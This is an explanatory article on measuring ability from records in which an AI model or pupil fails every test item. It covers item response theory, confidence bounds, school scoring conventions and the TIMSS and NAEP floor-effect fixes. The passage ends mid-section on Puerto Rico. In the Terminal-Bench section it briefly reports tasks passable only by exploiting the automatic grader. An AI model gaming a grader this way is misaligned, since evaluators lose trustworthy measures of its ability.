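# What it means when an AI model fails every item in a test

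## Why an all-fail record gives a limit and no estimate

People who evaluate AI models, like school examiners, set a number of questions or tasks (items), score each one as a success or a failure, and infer a level of skill from the results. This inference needs both successes and failures. If a model fails every item in every attempt, it has an all-fail record, and the usual method can't measure its ability.

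Such records are common in AI testing because the designers of hard benchmarks look for tasks that current models cannot do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 kinds of visual task with five items in each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best total of the six models on the exam, 9 items out of 85, but scored zero out of five on 11 of the 17 kinds. These included Bounded Face Counting, where three human participants got every item right and three of Anthropic's Claude models got one item each. One success in five is a poor result, but it is enough to estimate a model's skill at the task. GPT-5.5's zero shows only that its skill is probably not high. Five failures are compatible both with narrow misses and with a complete inability to interpret what it was shown.

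### Ability, difficulty and slope

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, treat skill as a quantity that nobody observes directly. They call it latent ability and write it as θ. Item response theory is a family of models that give the chance of success on an item as a function of the test taker's θ and the item's properties. Its main assumption is that only one characteristic of the test taker affects that chance, as *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) explains for non-mathematicians. Real tests seldom meet this assumption fully, but many come close enough for the theory to work.

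The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Each item has one number, its difficulty b, on the same scale as θ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of passing it. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, and passes the item 73% of the time. It passes 88% of the time if its ability is two logits above the difficulty, and 27% of the time if it is one logit below.

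The two-parameter logistic model adds a slope a, which sets how fast the chance of success climbs near the item's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, worked out this model in detail and noted that Rasch's model is the special case in which all items have the same slope. (Birnbaum's formula usually includes a constant of 1.7, which brings the curve close to the normal distribution; without it, θ stays in logits.) Slopes vary in practice. In data from 3,805 examinees, Birnbaum found that the correlation between an item and the ability it measures ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even after excluding the most extreme tenth of items.

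### The likelihood of failing everything

The chance of failing an item is one minus the chance of passing it, which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))). If the results on different items are independent once ability is fixed, an assumption with the name local independence, the chance of failing all of them is the product of the separate chances:

L(θ) = ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

This product, as a function of ability θ, is the likelihood of the all-fail record. The standard estimate of ability is the θ that maximises the likelihood. But every factor in the product grows as θ falls, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. No finite θ maximises it, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is minus infinity.

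Newton's method, which software uses to estimate ability, starts from a guess and improves it step by step until the steps become negligible. *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (de Ayala, 2022) applies it to a five-item Rasch test whose taker passed the two easiest items and failed the rest, and the estimate settles at −0.84 after three steps. In the Rasch case, the method solves for the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number. If the observed number is zero, only an infinitely low ability meets this condition. For a taker who fails all five items on a test with difficulties from 0 to 4, a search that starts at θ = 0 moves to −1.55, then −2.70, then −3.75, and continues to drop by about one logit per step without end.

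This happens with real pupils too. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, scored 1,500 students on 31 mathematics items from a Colorado state test. One student had got everything wrong and two had got everything right, and the software returned minus infinity and plus infinity for them. Livingston's remark about the perfect scorer applies in reverse: the ability is high, nobody knows how high, and finding out would take a harder test. (Testing programmes that must report a number have ways of assigning one anyway.)

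### Five failed items

An all-fail record does limit ability from above. Take a test with five Rasch items at difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model that makes one attempt at each and fails all five. Birnbaum gives the general rule for a confidence limit. For a 95% upper bound, find the ability at which a score as low as the observed one has a chance of exactly 5%; any higher ability would make the result rarer still. No score is lower than zero, so here the rule amounts to solving L(θ) = 0.05. The equation has no tidy solution by hand, but a numerical search gives θ = 1.28, and anyone with a calculator can check it:

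| Item difficulty | Chance of success at θ = 1.28 | Chance of failure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.430 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.673 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.848 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.938 | 0.050 |

The bound is *above* the easiest item. It is tempting to reason that a model which failed an item of difficulty 0 must have an ability below 0, and the table shows why that is wrong. A model at 1.28 would pass the easiest item about 78% of the time and would average 1.9 successes over the whole test. It would also score nothing about once in twenty sittings, and a 95% bound cannot exclude a one-in-twenty event. (Repeated attempts at the same items tighten matters considerably.)

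The easy items lower the bound the most. A failure on the item at difficulty 0 alone would give a bound of ln 19, or 2.94 logits. Adding the items at 1 and 2 lowers it to 1.41, and adding the two hardest items lowers it only to 1.28. Nearly everyone fails very hard items, so failing one rules out very little. A hundred failed items at difficulty 10 would give a bound of 6.5, which is weaker than the 2.94 from the single failed item at difficulty 0.

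An all-fail record gives no matching lower bound. To find one, an evaluator would look for the ability below which a score of zero or more became improbable, but a score of zero or more is certain at every ability. The evaluator also can't use the familiar "estimate plus or minus two standard errors", because there is no estimate to center it on. That approximation is unreliable on short tests in general. Klauer (1991), in *Exact and Best Confidence Intervals for the Ability Parameter of the Rasch Model*, derived exact intervals because the approximate ones are not valid for tests of moderate length. Liu, Han and Johnson (2017), in *The UMP Exact Test and the Confidence Interval for Person Parameters*, extended exact methods to a wider class of item response models for much the same reason.

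The figure of 1.28 is also not a wall. It comes from the choice of 95%. Ask for 90% confidence and the bound is 0.88; ask for 99% and it is 2.01. Underneath these numbers, the chance of failing everything fades gradually as ability rises:

| Ability θ | Chance of failing all five | Test information |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9999 | 0.00007 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| −2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
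| 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

A model at θ = −0.66 has a 50% chance of failing all five items. A model at θ = 0 has a 50% chance of passing the easiest item, but would still fail all five 30% of the time.

Steeper slopes make the limit firmer. Doubling every slope to 2 lowers the 95% bound to 1.01. Birnbaum describes the extreme case, in which the curve is so steep that it becomes a step. A test taker whose ability is below the item's difficulty then always fails, and one whose ability is above it always succeeds. With such items, one failure at difficulty 0 would prove an ability below 0, and the argument about the easiest item would be correct. But if a model passes an item on one run and fails it on the next, the item's curve is not a step.

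### Censored, missing and truncated results

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. A laboratory that tests water for lead with an instrument sensitive to one microgram per litre may have to report "less than one", which gives an upper limit on the amount of lead but no estimate of it. An all-fail record is a censored measurement of ability in the same sense. The five item scores are complete observations, but they show only that the model's ability lies somewhere in the range where this test gives zeros. Unlike the laboratory's limit, the upper end of that range is not sharp.

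Missing data are different because nobody took the measurement. A failed item contributes a factor of 1 / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))) to the product, but item response theory leaves a missing response out, as *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) does in fitting the two-parameter model to incomplete results. Suppose an evaluator with a small budget runs only the items at difficulties 3 and 4, sees two failures, and enters zeros for the three easier items as well. The five zeros give an upper bound of 1.28, but the two actual failures support only a looser upper bound of 4.72. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* warns that estimates may still be biased when missing items are left out, if the reason a result is missing is related to what it would have been.

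Truncation removes the cases beyond the limit from the data, and the analyst may not know how many there were. A leaderboard that listed only models with at least one success would be truncated. On the five-item test, a model at θ = −2 has an 18% chance of being listed, and it is listed only when it scores better than usual, so the weak models on the list look better than they are. An analyst can correct for this by dividing each listed model's likelihood by its chance of being listed, 1 − L(θ). That correction makes no sense for a censored record, because the table still includes the model that scored zero.

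### Why hard items carry no information about weak models

The table's last column gives the test information, which measures how sharply a test separates a test taker at a given ability from one slightly above or below. For a single item it is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of success at that ability. The information of a test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over its square root. P × (1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative about test takers whose ability matches its difficulty. *Model estimation*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with three items at difficulties −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the harder ones having steeper slopes. That test is useful mainly for abilities between 0 and 2 and measures poorly elsewhere.

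Far below the easiest item, P is close to zero and so is the product P(1 − P). On a Rasch test, the information there shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each further logit down. The five-item test would have a standard error of 2.4 logits at θ = −2, nearly 10 at −5, and about 118 at −10. The odds of passing the easiest item are about 1 to 150 for a model at −5 and 1 to 22,000 for a model at −10. Yet both would fail all five items about 99% of the time or more, so an all-fail record is almost no evidence for one level over the other.

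This region is the test's floor. On multiple-choice items, the floor is at the guessing rate instead of zero, so Birnbaum's models for such items include a minimum chance of success.

*ISA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on programming puzzle games, includes an example of a floor. Its strongest model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 56 of 92 tasks overall. On the game SIC-1, it solved 13 of 31 tasks, Qwen3 32B solved 4, and the other models solved between none and three. No model solved any of the ten tasks in the game BOX-256. The other games give good reason to think Gemma-4 is stronger than the rest, but the BOX-256 scores don't distinguish between the models.

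### A zero score is not zero ability

No point on the ability scale represents having no ability. *Model estimation* points out that adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Relabeling the five items as 10 to 14 would change the upper bound to 11.28, even though the model and its failures are the same. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with the Celsius scale, on which zero degrees does not mean an absence of heat, and adds that a zero on a benchmark seldom implies complete incapability.

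Scoring rules can also give zeros to partly competent work. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge work, gives a model zero for the whole task if it misreads the type of problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the type correctly on 27.9% of tasks, and on a typical task most leading models scored zero. On the tasks where they identified it correctly, twelve models averaged between 72% and 84%. A zero on this benchmark mostly means that the model misread the problem, and its skill at the rest of the task wasn't measured.

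Some zeros have nothing to do with the model's ability. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of long computer tasks, and found 125 tasks that no model had legitimately passed. They checked whether each task's reference solution worked, whether the computing environment had held up, and whether the automatic grader could be cheated. Only 78 of the 125 were credible unsolved tasks. Of the rest, 14 had broken reference solutions, 8 had mostly infrastructure failures, 4 could be passed only by exploiting the grader, and 21 had too little evidence to tell whether they were solvable. The results show the same 0% for a credible task that models failed in 33 trials, with the typical failed trial using about 275,000 output tokens, and for another task on which all 18 attempts crashed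 before any real work began.

Bad items can make the upper bound much too low, and the easiest item has the largest effect. If the easiest item in the five-item test, at difficulty 0, turned out to be impossible to pass, failing it would tell us nothing about the model. The other four failures would put the bound at 2.32 instead of 1.28.

The multiplication treats the failures as independent once ability is fixed, but Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems systematically violate this kind of assumption. Their performance shifts with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, and one such shift can affect many items at once. If one badly worded instruction caused all five failures, the evidence is closer to one failure than to five. In the worst case, where the failures are as tightly linked as possible, the chance of failing every item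 would equal the chance of failing the easiest one. The bound would then go back up to 2.94 logits, the ability at which a model would pass that item 95% of the time.

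## How school tests score a pupil with every answer wrong

A state that tests every pupil has to report a score for each one, including a pupil who got every answer wrong. Smarter Balanced (2026), a consortium of US states that share tests of English and mathematics, publishes a specification for calculating these scores. The specification uses maximum likelihood to estimate ability, which gives minus infinity when every answer is wrong, so it allows states to either assign a fixed lowest score or add half a point to the pupil's result on one item. Statisticians have devised several other methods.

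Maximum likelihood estimation picks the ability at which the expected score equals the observed score, and no finite ability gives an expected score of zero. Most remedies replace the zero with a fraction of a success, but they differ in how large the fraction is and where it comes from. The five-item test, with difficulties 0 to 4 and every item failed once, shows how much these differences change the ability estimate.

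### A fixed lowest score

For third-grade mathematics, the lowest ability that Smarter Balanced reports is θ = −4.1132. Multiplying this by 79.3, adding 2514.9 and rounding gives a printed score of 2189. The lowest score rises with the grade, to 2204 in fourth grade and 2280 in high school. These values date from 2014–15. Member states can keep them, choose others that leave no more than 2% of pupils below the limit, or drop the limits.

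A printed score of 2189 doesn't always mean that the pupil got everything wrong. Pupils with a few right answers also get 2189 if their estimate falls below the limit, although the consortium keeps the original estimate on file. The test counts as attempted once a pupil answers one question in each of its two parts, and the scoring rules count unanswered questions as wrong. A pupil who gets those two questions wrong and leaves the rest blank can therefore receive the same score as one who answers every question wrong.

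Another convention sets the limit by the length of the test. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding*, a paper on guessing in tests, attributes to Baker and Kim a lower limit of minus the logarithm of twice the number of items, which is −2.30 for five items. The rule ignores difficulty, so five items at difficulties 10 to 14 would also give −2.30, even though failing all of them would rule out much less.

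### Half a point

The consortium's other option adds 0.5 to the pupil's score on the item with the smallest slope. All items in the five-item test have the same slope, so it doesn't matter which one receives the 0.5. The estimate is −0.90, the ability at which a test taker would average 0.5 correct answers on the test.

Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, justifies the half by noting that real scores are whole numbers, so an expected score below 0.5 is nearer to zero than to one. The half-point rule puts the test taker at the top of that range, so its estimate is generous. Other fractions are also used. The manual for Winsteps, a program that fits Rasch models, says on its page *EXTRSC= extreme score correction for extreme measures* that no size of adjustment is "correct". It cites Joseph Berkson's recommendation of 0.5 and work by John Tukey that supports 0.167.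 On the five-item test, Tukey's fraction would lower the estimate from −0.90 to −2.16.

Wright lists eight approaches and considers most of the differences between them hair-splitting. His rule of thumb is that a zero should score at least one logit below a single success, and that a gap of more than 1.2 logits needs a convincing justification. One success on the five-item test gives an estimate of 0.07, so the rule would put a zero between −0.93 and −1.13. Two of the approaches he lists give estimates outside that range. One uses the ability at which a pupil has an even chance of scoring zero, which is −0.66. The other uses the highest ability that is significantly below the estimate for one success, which is −2.00. These estimates differ by 1.3 logits, so the choice of approach matters on a test this short with items this far apart.

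### Warm's weighted likelihood

Thomas Warm published his method in 1989 to reduce a general bias in maximum likelihood, which tends to put test takers too far from the middle of the test. The blog post dexter's *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020), from the makers of a test-analysis package, explains how it works. Frederic Lord had worked out the approximate size of the bias and proposed subtracting it from the estimate, but nobody can usefully correct an estimate of minus infinity. Warm instead multiplied the likelihood by the square root of the test information, I(θ), before looking for the maximum. For Rasch items, the maximum is where

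observed successes − expected successes + J / (2I) = 0

Here J is the rate at which the information changes with ability, the sum of P(1 − P)(1 − 2P) over the items. The weighting in effect adds a bonus of J / (2I) successes to the score. This bonus approaches one half far below the easiest item and shrinks as ability rises towards the middle of the test. At θ = −1.32, J is 0.212 and I is 0.299, which gives a bonus of 0.35. The expected number of successes there is also 0.35, so −1.32 is Warm's estimate for the five failures. Its standard error, by the usual formula, is 1.8 logits.

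If all n items have the same difficulty, the estimate for a test taker with x successes is that difficulty plus ln((x + ½) / (n − x + ½)) logits. According to dexter, this is the same as a correction Haldane proposed in 1956, which adds half a success and one whole item. A test taker who failed all five items on a test of equally hard items would get an estimate 2.40 logits below the items' difficulty.

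### Posterior modes and posterior means

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, the distribution of ability assumed before seeing the results. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, and the score can be either its peak (the posterior mode) or its average (the posterior mean). When every answer is wrong, the likelihood levels off as ability falls, while a normal prior drops towards zero, so the posterior always peaks at a finite ability.

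With a normal prior centered on 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the posterior mode for an all-fail record is the ability θ at which the expected number of successes equals −θ / σ². The mode is −0.62 when σ is 1 and −1.90 when σ is 3, because the wider prior pulls the estimate less strongly toward 0.

Bock and Mislevy, in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, recommended the posterior mean for computerised adaptive tests, which choose each item according to the answers so far. The program can compute it without a step-by-step search. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each of a limited number of abilities, then averages the abilities using those products as weights. At θ = −1, for example, a standard normal prior is 0.61 times as high as at its centre and the chance of failing all five items is 0.60, so −1 gets a weight of 0.36. Using the eight whole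 numbers from −4 to 3 gives a mean of −0.67, which a finer grid doesn't change. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 lowers the mean to −2.60.

The test contributed little information. After five failures, the posterior standard deviation is 0.83 under the first prior, down from 1, and 1.95 under the second, down from 3.

Warm's weighting is mathematically a prior too, known as Jeffreys prior, but he didn't think of it as one. In a remark that dexter quotes, he objected that ordinary priors would require a Bayesian to use different priors for two groups with different known distributions of ability. On the five-item test, if one pupil's group averages 0 and another's averages −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior modes for the same five failures are −0.62 and −2.17. Using the group averages would make the scores more accurate on average if the groups differ,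 but it would be hard to explain to the second pupil's parents. Warm's weight depends only on the test, so both pupils would get −1.32.

According to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, operational adaptive tests commonly use the posterior mean early on, when an unbroken run of wrong answers is likely, and maximum likelihood for the final score, because developers want to avoid the prior's bias. A pupil who gets every item wrong can therefore finish the test without a final score.

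### Maximum likelihood with fences

Han proposed a different repair in 2016, and *Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST* (Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk, 2019) describes and tests it. The scorer adds two imaginary items, called fences, to every record. One is very easy, with a difficulty at the bottom of the scale, and every test taker passes it by definition. The other is very hard, and every test taker fails it. Every record then has at least one success and one failure, so ordinary maximum likelihood can produce a finite score. The fences have steep slopes, typically 3, so they barely affect the scores of test takers whose ability is well between the two difficulties.

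With fences at −3.5 and 3.5, the five failures give an estimate of −2.46. However, the fences must lie outside the range of the real items, and the hardest real item here has a difficulty of 4. Fences at −4.5 and 4.5 meet this requirement and give −3.21. The upper fence has almost no effect when every answer is wrong, so almost all of the change comes from moving the lower fence, an imaginary easy item, down by one logit.

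### One record, many scores

| Method | Score θ | Expected successes at that ability | Chance of failing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −∞ | 0 | 1 |
| Posterior mode, prior SD 1 | −0.62 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Posterior mean, prior SD 1 | −0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Half a point | −0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Warm | −1.32 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Posterior mode, prior SD 3 | −1.90 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Fences at ±3.5 | −2.46 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
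| Posterior mean, prior SD 3 | −2.60 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Fences at ±4.5 | −3.21 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Fixed score, third-grade mathematics value | −4.11 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The data are the same in every row, but the finite scores run from −0.62 to −4.11. A test taker at the top of that range has odds of about 1 to 2 on the easiest item, and one at the bottom has odds of about 1 to 61. Each score depends on an assumption, whether that is the width of a prior, the position of a fence, or a policy decision about third-graders. All the scores are compatible with the upper bound of 1.28. The five failures alone cannot settle which score is best, because a lower score always makes them more likely, as the last column shows.

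### Guessing and the pattern fail, fail, pass

A record with a success in it can have the same problem if the items are multiple-choice. The three-parameter logistic model adds a minimum chance of success, c, for guessing:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A test has three questions with four options each, so c is 0.25. The questions have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 and slopes of 1. A pupil fails the first two and passes the third. If the model leaves out guessing, the maximum likelihood estimate of the pupil's ability is 0.20. If the model includes guessing, the probability of this pattern is 0.03 at θ = 1, 0.07 at θ = 0, and 0.14 (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25) for a pupil so weak that every answer is a blind guess. The likelihood keeps rising as θ falls, so the estimate is again minus infinity.

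The model treats the correct answer on the hardest item as a lucky guess, because a pupil able to solve that item would probably have solved the easier ones. A pupil who passed only the easiest item would get a finite estimate of −0.25, even though both pupils have one right answer out of three.

A rule that applies only to scores of zero will miss the first pupil. Smarter Balanced doesn't have this problem, because its model has no guessing parameter. Fences and normal priors work for both kinds of record, because they make very low abilities improbable whatever the pattern of answers. With a standard normal prior, the mode for fail, fail, pass is −0.41.

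### How the methods perform in simulations

Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk compared fences with maximum likelihood and the posterior mean on simulated test takers, whose true abilities they knew. They used 159 items from the 2015 eighth-grade mathematics test of TIMSS, an international comparison of school systems. The items had an average guessing parameter of 0.21. The simulated tests adapted in stages. Everyone took the same first block, and the results decided which of three blocks came next. The tests had two or three stages, with blocks of 5, 10, 15 or 20 items. Abilities followed either a standard normal distribution or a uniform one from −3 to 3, with 5,000 test takers in each. Combined with the three scoring methods, these variations made 48 conditions.

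The posterior mean had the smallest errors. Its lowest root mean square errors were 0.29 on two-stage tests and 0.25 on three-stage tests, both with blocks of 20 items and normally distributed abilities. Fences did slightly worse than the posterior mean but much better than plain maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood did worst with five-item blocks and uniformly distributed abilities, where its errors were 6.02 on two-stage tests and 4.25 on three-stage tests.

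No true ability lies beyond 3 in either direction, so estimates within that range could not produce an error of 6.02. Maximum likelihood must have placed some test takers far outside it. The likely cause is records with no finite estimate, and with this much guessing they need not have been all-fail records. Much of the fences' advantage probably comes from preventing these few absurd values. The posterior mean also has an advantage because, by construction, it minimises the average squared error if the prior matches the population.

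The findings on bias are harder to interpret. Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk conclude that maximum likelihood is less biased than the posterior mean, especially at extreme abilities, but they also report that maximum likelihood had the largest bias at the extremes when abilities were normally distributed.

*Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) focuses on keeping pupils in a sensible order, a separate aim from low average error. A vertical scale puts pupils from different grades on one scale of ability. The study used a simulation and data from a working school test to check whether each method gave pupils with every answer wrong a finite score below both the difficulties of the items they had seen and the maximum-likelihood scores of pupils with one correct answer. Methods based on maximum likelihood met these conditions, as did fixed constants.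 Posterior modes met them when the prior had a standard deviation of 4 or more.

A narrow prior can fail because the center of a vertical scale may be far from a young pupil's level. If the five items are moved down to difficulties −4 to 0 and the prior stays a standard normal centered on 0, the posterior mode for five failures is −2.27. That is well above the difficulty of the easiest item, which the pupil failed, and above the −3.93 that maximum likelihood gives a pupil with one success. A prior with a standard deviation of 4 gives −5.38, which puts the pupil with no successes below the pupil with one. So the posterior mean's small average error in one study doesn't make a narrow prior a good choice for scoring all-wrong records. The 2022 study also found that some methods behaved differently across grades and between all-wrong and all-right records, which is a reason to check them on the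 actual test.

### Fair reports and false precision

The case for assigning a number is strongest when reporting results for groups. Wright notes that indefinite values are awkward to report and hard to use in means and standard deviations. Leaving out the all-fail pupils would be worse, because a school's average would rise whenever a weak pupil scored zero instead of one. In a class of 25, scoring one such pupil at −4.11 instead of −0.62 lowers the class mean by only 0.14 logits, and it doesn't change the median if the pupil is in the bottom half either way. Smarter Balanced offers the median as one option for reporting a school's results on parts of a shortened test that have too few items for individual scores, provided at least 20 pupils took it.

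A fixed score is also predictable, because every third-grader in the state with nothing right gets 2189, whichever items the adaptive test selected. The pupil's achievement level would be the same for any score below 2381, since the lowest of the four levels covers that whole range.

For a single pupil, a score of 2189 is much less reliable than it looks. The specification caps the standard error at 2.5 on the θ scale. On the five-item test, the formula gives 6.3 at −4.11, so the cap would cut it by more than half without any new evidence about the pupil. Comparisons over time are also misleading. A pupil who gets every answer wrong in both third and fourth grade goes from 2189 to 2204. That 15-point gain comes entirely from the table of lowest scores and doesn't show how much the pupil learned.

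Wright defends giving a pupil with every answer wrong a score just below the test's range, arguing that nobody would have given the pupil the test without thinking it relevant. This is a fair assumption about a third-grader taking a third-grade test, because teachers and earlier results give some idea of what third-graders can do. The assumption is much weaker for an AI benchmark whose designers picked the tasks because current models fail them.

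## How TIMSS and the US national assessment added easier questions

Easier questions give more information about weak pupils, who pass some of them and fail others. A scoring rule can assign a number to an all-wrong record, but it adds no information about what the pupil can do. Two large testing programmes wrote easier questions after many pupils had scored at or near the floor. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) compares school systems in the fourth and eighth grades every four years, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) compares US states and territories. Because both report on populations, one pupil who gets nothing right is not a problem for them, but a large share of a country's pupils doing so is.

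### Achievement "too low for estimation"

TIMSS classifies a pupil's achievement as too low to estimate if the pupil did no better than someone could by guessing at the multiple-choice questions. The pupil still gets a score, because TIMSS draws several "plausible values" for each pupil, which are random picks from the abilities that fit the pupil's answers. The calculation also uses background data, so two pupils with no right answers can get different scores if their backgrounds differ, according to *It is time to examine low performance in learning assessments*, an article from SCOPE, a UNESCO project on progress in education.

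The IEA, the international association that runs TIMSS, publishes each country's share of pupils too low for estimation. In IEA's *Percentages of Students with Mathematics Achievement Too Low for Estimation*, which covers eighth-grade results from 2023, a country gets one warning symbol if the share is above 15% and another if it is above 25%. The first expresses reservations about reliability, and the second means that the test did not reliably measure the country's average. The 2023 table also has a separate column for pupils with zero points. Six countries got a warning:

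| Country | Too low for estimation | Zero points | Average correct | Average missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 63% | 13% | 12% | 33% |
| Kuwait | 20% | 1% | 24% | 11% |
| South Africa (ninth grade) | 20% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Brazil | 18% | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Palestine | 17% | 5% | 23% | 4% |
| Iran | 16% | 1% | 29% | 18% |

Written answers make up at least half the points in any TIMSS test. A pupil who guessed at every multiple-choice question, with four options each, and got nothing else right would score at most 12.5% on average. The average pupil in Côte d'Ivoire got 12%.

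The fourth-grade table for the same year, TIMSS's *Percentages of Students with Mathematics Achievement Too Low for Estimation*, has warnings for only two countries. In Iran, 21% of pupils had achievement too low for estimation and 4% scored zero points. In Brazil, the figures were 16% and 5%.

### How guessing hides a floor

Counting only the pupils who scored zero would miss most of those whom these tests failed to measure. Among the pupils in Kuwait and South Africa whom the eighth-grade test could not measure, only about one in twenty scored zero. The rest got some questions right, but no more than they could have by guessing.

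SCOPE gives an example from Kuwait, where 34% of pupils scored zero on 12 questions that required a written answer, but only 3% did on 15 multiple-choice questions. Guessing means that few pupils score zero on multiple-choice questions, even when the questions are too hard for them. If each question has four options, a pupil who guesses blindly at all 15 has a 1.3% chance of getting every one wrong (0.75 to the power of 15) and a 54% chance of getting four or more right. After an adjustment for guessing, about 25% of the pupils probably also scored too low on the multiple-choice part for their ability to be estimated.

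The consequences are worse if a testing programme ignores guessing when it sets its standards. SCOPE describes a 2013 assessment in Latin America in which three-quarters of the pupils who did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice reading questions still counted as proficient readers. The test had too few easy questions to show what those pupils could do, so there was almost no evidence that they were proficient.

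### What the easier versions of TIMSS changed

In 2015 TIMSS introduced a separate fourth-grade test, TIMSS Numeracy, for pupils who would probably find the regular one too hard. It covered fundamental mathematical knowledge, procedures and problem-solving strategies (Martin, Mullis and Hooper, 2016, *Methods and Procedures in TIMSS 2015*). The developers wrote and tried out 151 items for it.

According to SCOPE, the number of countries with reliability problems caused by floor effects fell from five in 2011 to two in 2015, largely because of the new, easier test, TIMSS Numeracy. Better evidence comes from Bahrain, Indonesia, Iran, Kuwait and Morocco, where pupils were randomly assigned to the regular test or the easier one. Scale scores were almost the same on the two tests. SCOPE takes this as a sign that the regular test separates weak pupils fairly well, partly because of the background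 data. It also means that the easier test did not inflate the results. But it did give more pupils a chance to answer something, at least among the less disadvantaged. Once the analysis allowed for guessing, many fewer of them had an effective zero on TIMSS Numeracy than on the regular test.

In 2019 eleven countries gave their fourth-graders a less difficult version of the mathematics test. Science had no such version, so the same countries' science results give some idea of what would have happened without it. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *Percentages of Students with Achievement Too Low for Estimation* has the figures for both subjects:

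| Country | Mathematics, less difficult version | Science, regular version |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 20% | 34% |
| Pakistan | 16% | 31% |
| Kuwait | 8% | 14% |
| Morocco | 6% | 17% |
| South Africa (fifth grade) | 6% | 28% |

All eleven countries that took the less difficult mathematics test had a larger share of pupils too low for estimation in science than in mathematics. Countries that took the regular mathematics test tended to show the opposite. Only three of the 17 that took it on paper had a larger share in science, which suggests that the science test wasn't simply harder. Countries weren't assigned to the versions at random, but South Africa's gap of 22 percentage points is hard to explain by anything except the easier questions. Even the less difficult test was too hard for some pupils. The Philippines and Pakistan still got a warning on it, and the average Filipino pupil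 answered 25% of its questions correctly. SCOPE's rule of thumb is that a floor effect affects fewer than about 10% of pupils if the average pupil can answer at least half the questions.

The eighth-grade tests had no easier version in 2019, and nine countries got a warning in mathematics. In 2023 TIMSS replaced the separate easy test with a new design, which Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues describe in *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*. The developers sorted 14 blocks of mathematics items into difficult, medium and easy, and combined them into more and less difficult booklets. Each block appears in two booklets, so the booklets overlap, and countries could give the two kinds in different proportions. Eight of the nine countries took part again, and the share of unmeasurable pupils fell in all eight. It went from 25% to 14% in Morocco, from 22% to 13% in Saudi Arabia and from 21% to 10%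 in Oman, but only from 21% to 20% in Kuwait. The booklets may not explain the whole fall, because some of the pupils may also have become better at mathematics and some countries moved from paper to screen.

### Puerto Rico's results in 2003 and 2005

The US national assessment, NAEP, took longer to add easier questions, and its designers first tried most of the alternatives. Puerto Rico's public schools must take part in NAEP's mathematics test to receive certain federal funds. They first took part in 2003, when about 3,000 pupils in each of the fourth and eighth grades took the test in Spanish. NAEP reports group averages on a scale from 0 to 500.

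The *Technical Report of the NAEP Mathematics Assessment in Puerto Rico* (2007), from the National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency that runs NAEP, gives average scores of 179 for Puerto Rico's fourth-graders and 234 for fourth-graders in public schools nationally. For eighth-graders the averages were 212 and 276. Only 9% of Puerto Rico's fourth-graders and 4% of its eighth-graders reached Basic, the lowest of NAEP's three achievement levels, compared with 76% and 67% nationally.

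Other figures cast doubt on whether these averages meant much. Fourth-graders in Puerto Rico left 25% of answers blank, compared with 7% nationally. On multiple-choice questions with four or five options, where random guessing would get 20% to 25% right, fourth-graders got 34% right and eighth-graders got 30%. On the longest written answers, fourth-graders earned 5% of the available points.

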